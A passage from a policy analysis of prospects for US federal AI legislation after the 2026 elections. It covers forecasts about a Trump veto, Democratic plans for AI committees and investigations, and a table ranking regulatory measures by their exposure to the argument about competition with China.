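Londono, of the Cato Institute, saw the veto threat as an opportunity for light rules. Hashim predicted a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He expected Republicans to defy Trump more readily after such a heavy defeat. He also thought Trump might sign the bill, because the companies were softening their opposition and Trump might replace the advisers who had served him badly.

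Both forecasts are consistent with the arithmetic. They differ over Trump, whose record partly supports each. He accepted voluntary model reviews in June 2026 and outside audits in the September accord, but opposed global regulation again in November. A reporting and auditing law would extend what he had already accepted. A licensing law would require him to reverse himself, so Londono's forecast seems safer for now. Trump also wants federal preemption, so Democrats could bargain with him if they are willing to weaken state laws.

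The election also changes whom opponents of regulation have to persuade. From January, Democrats will hold the speakership and the committee chairs, so opponents will need either 41 senators to block a vote, or a veto from Trump and just over a third of either chamber to sustain it.

### What Democrats plan to do

Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue, and Hashim didn't think it had decided many votes outside some local races. Voters can call several issues a major factor, and the poll's question combined frontier AI with data centres that might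 raise their bills.

Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails on AI quickly, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). John Hickenlooper's letter of 19 November to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, which doesn't mention China, asked the next majority leader for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". He wanted outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, rules that would hold companies accountable, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement. He called the two years before the presidential election an "audition" for the party.

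In his reply, Van Hollen addressed competition by including stricter export controls. He also called for mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers, Giella reported. Van Hollen said the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the antitrust bill that Schumer never brought to the floor in 2022, deserved full Senate consideration. The leadership contest was still open at the end of November.

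The proposals for a new committee are partly meant to settle disputes over committee jurisdiction. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Gallego's office published a similar request for a committee to study how to set safeguards while keeping the American lead. Hickenlooper wanted a select committee only as a complement to the existing ones.

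Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a potentially stronger option, a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek. Congress created that committee in 1946 and, unusually for a joint committee, let it send bills to the floor of both chambers. An AI committee with the same power could greatly shorten a bill's path to a vote. But the atomic committee became a strong promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry.

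In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Republican Nathaniel Moran. Whitesides said that having to either do nothing or ban AI was "a false choice". A caucus can't approve or block bills, but it could help find the 28 to 31 Republicans needed to override a veto. But Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, said he didn't think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it", pointing to the industry's election money.

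Democrats can also investigate without Trump's consent. They will gain subpoena power when Congress convenes on 3 January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists plans for investigations ranging from chips to data centres. Hakeem Jeffries promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Hearings can make an issue more important to voters, but Newton warned that years of attention to social media after 2016 had produced no meaningful federal rules.

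### Which measures are most exposed

The table ranks measures from least to most vulnerable to the disarmament argument. It leaves out chip controls because the argument mostly supports them.

| Measure | What the United States could lose | Outlook under a Trump veto |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, incident notices and audits | Probably days of its lead | Best, since he has accepted voluntary versions |
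| Testing before release, with a deadline | Weeks of sales, but less research time | Possible, especially in exchange for preemption |
| Liability for serious harm | Hard to predict, because companies might become more cautious | Weak without industry support |
| Licensing | Months, if approval is slow and also holds up research | Poor |
| Mutual slowdown | Little if China complies, much if it cheats unnoticed | Depends on Trump reaching a deal with Xi |
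| Ban on recursive self-improvement in the United States alone | Much of the recent gain in speed | Poor |
| Pause in the United States alone | A month of the lead for every month it lasts, if China continues at its normal pace | Very poor |

How these policies rank depends on their details. A licensing agency that decided within two weeks would be less exposed to the China argument than a testing law without a deadline, and a mutual slowdown with good inspections could threaten the American lead less than either.

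Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, tried to answer the disarmament argument. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reported on 7 December that she wanted an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres, and an end to chip sales to China. The combination makes sense because weaker Chinese competition would make an American pause less risky. If tighter controls cut China's pace by a quarter, a six-month pause would shrink the American lead by four and a half months instead of six. But Chinese companies were already buying few chips legally, so ending those sales might slow them by much less than a quarter.
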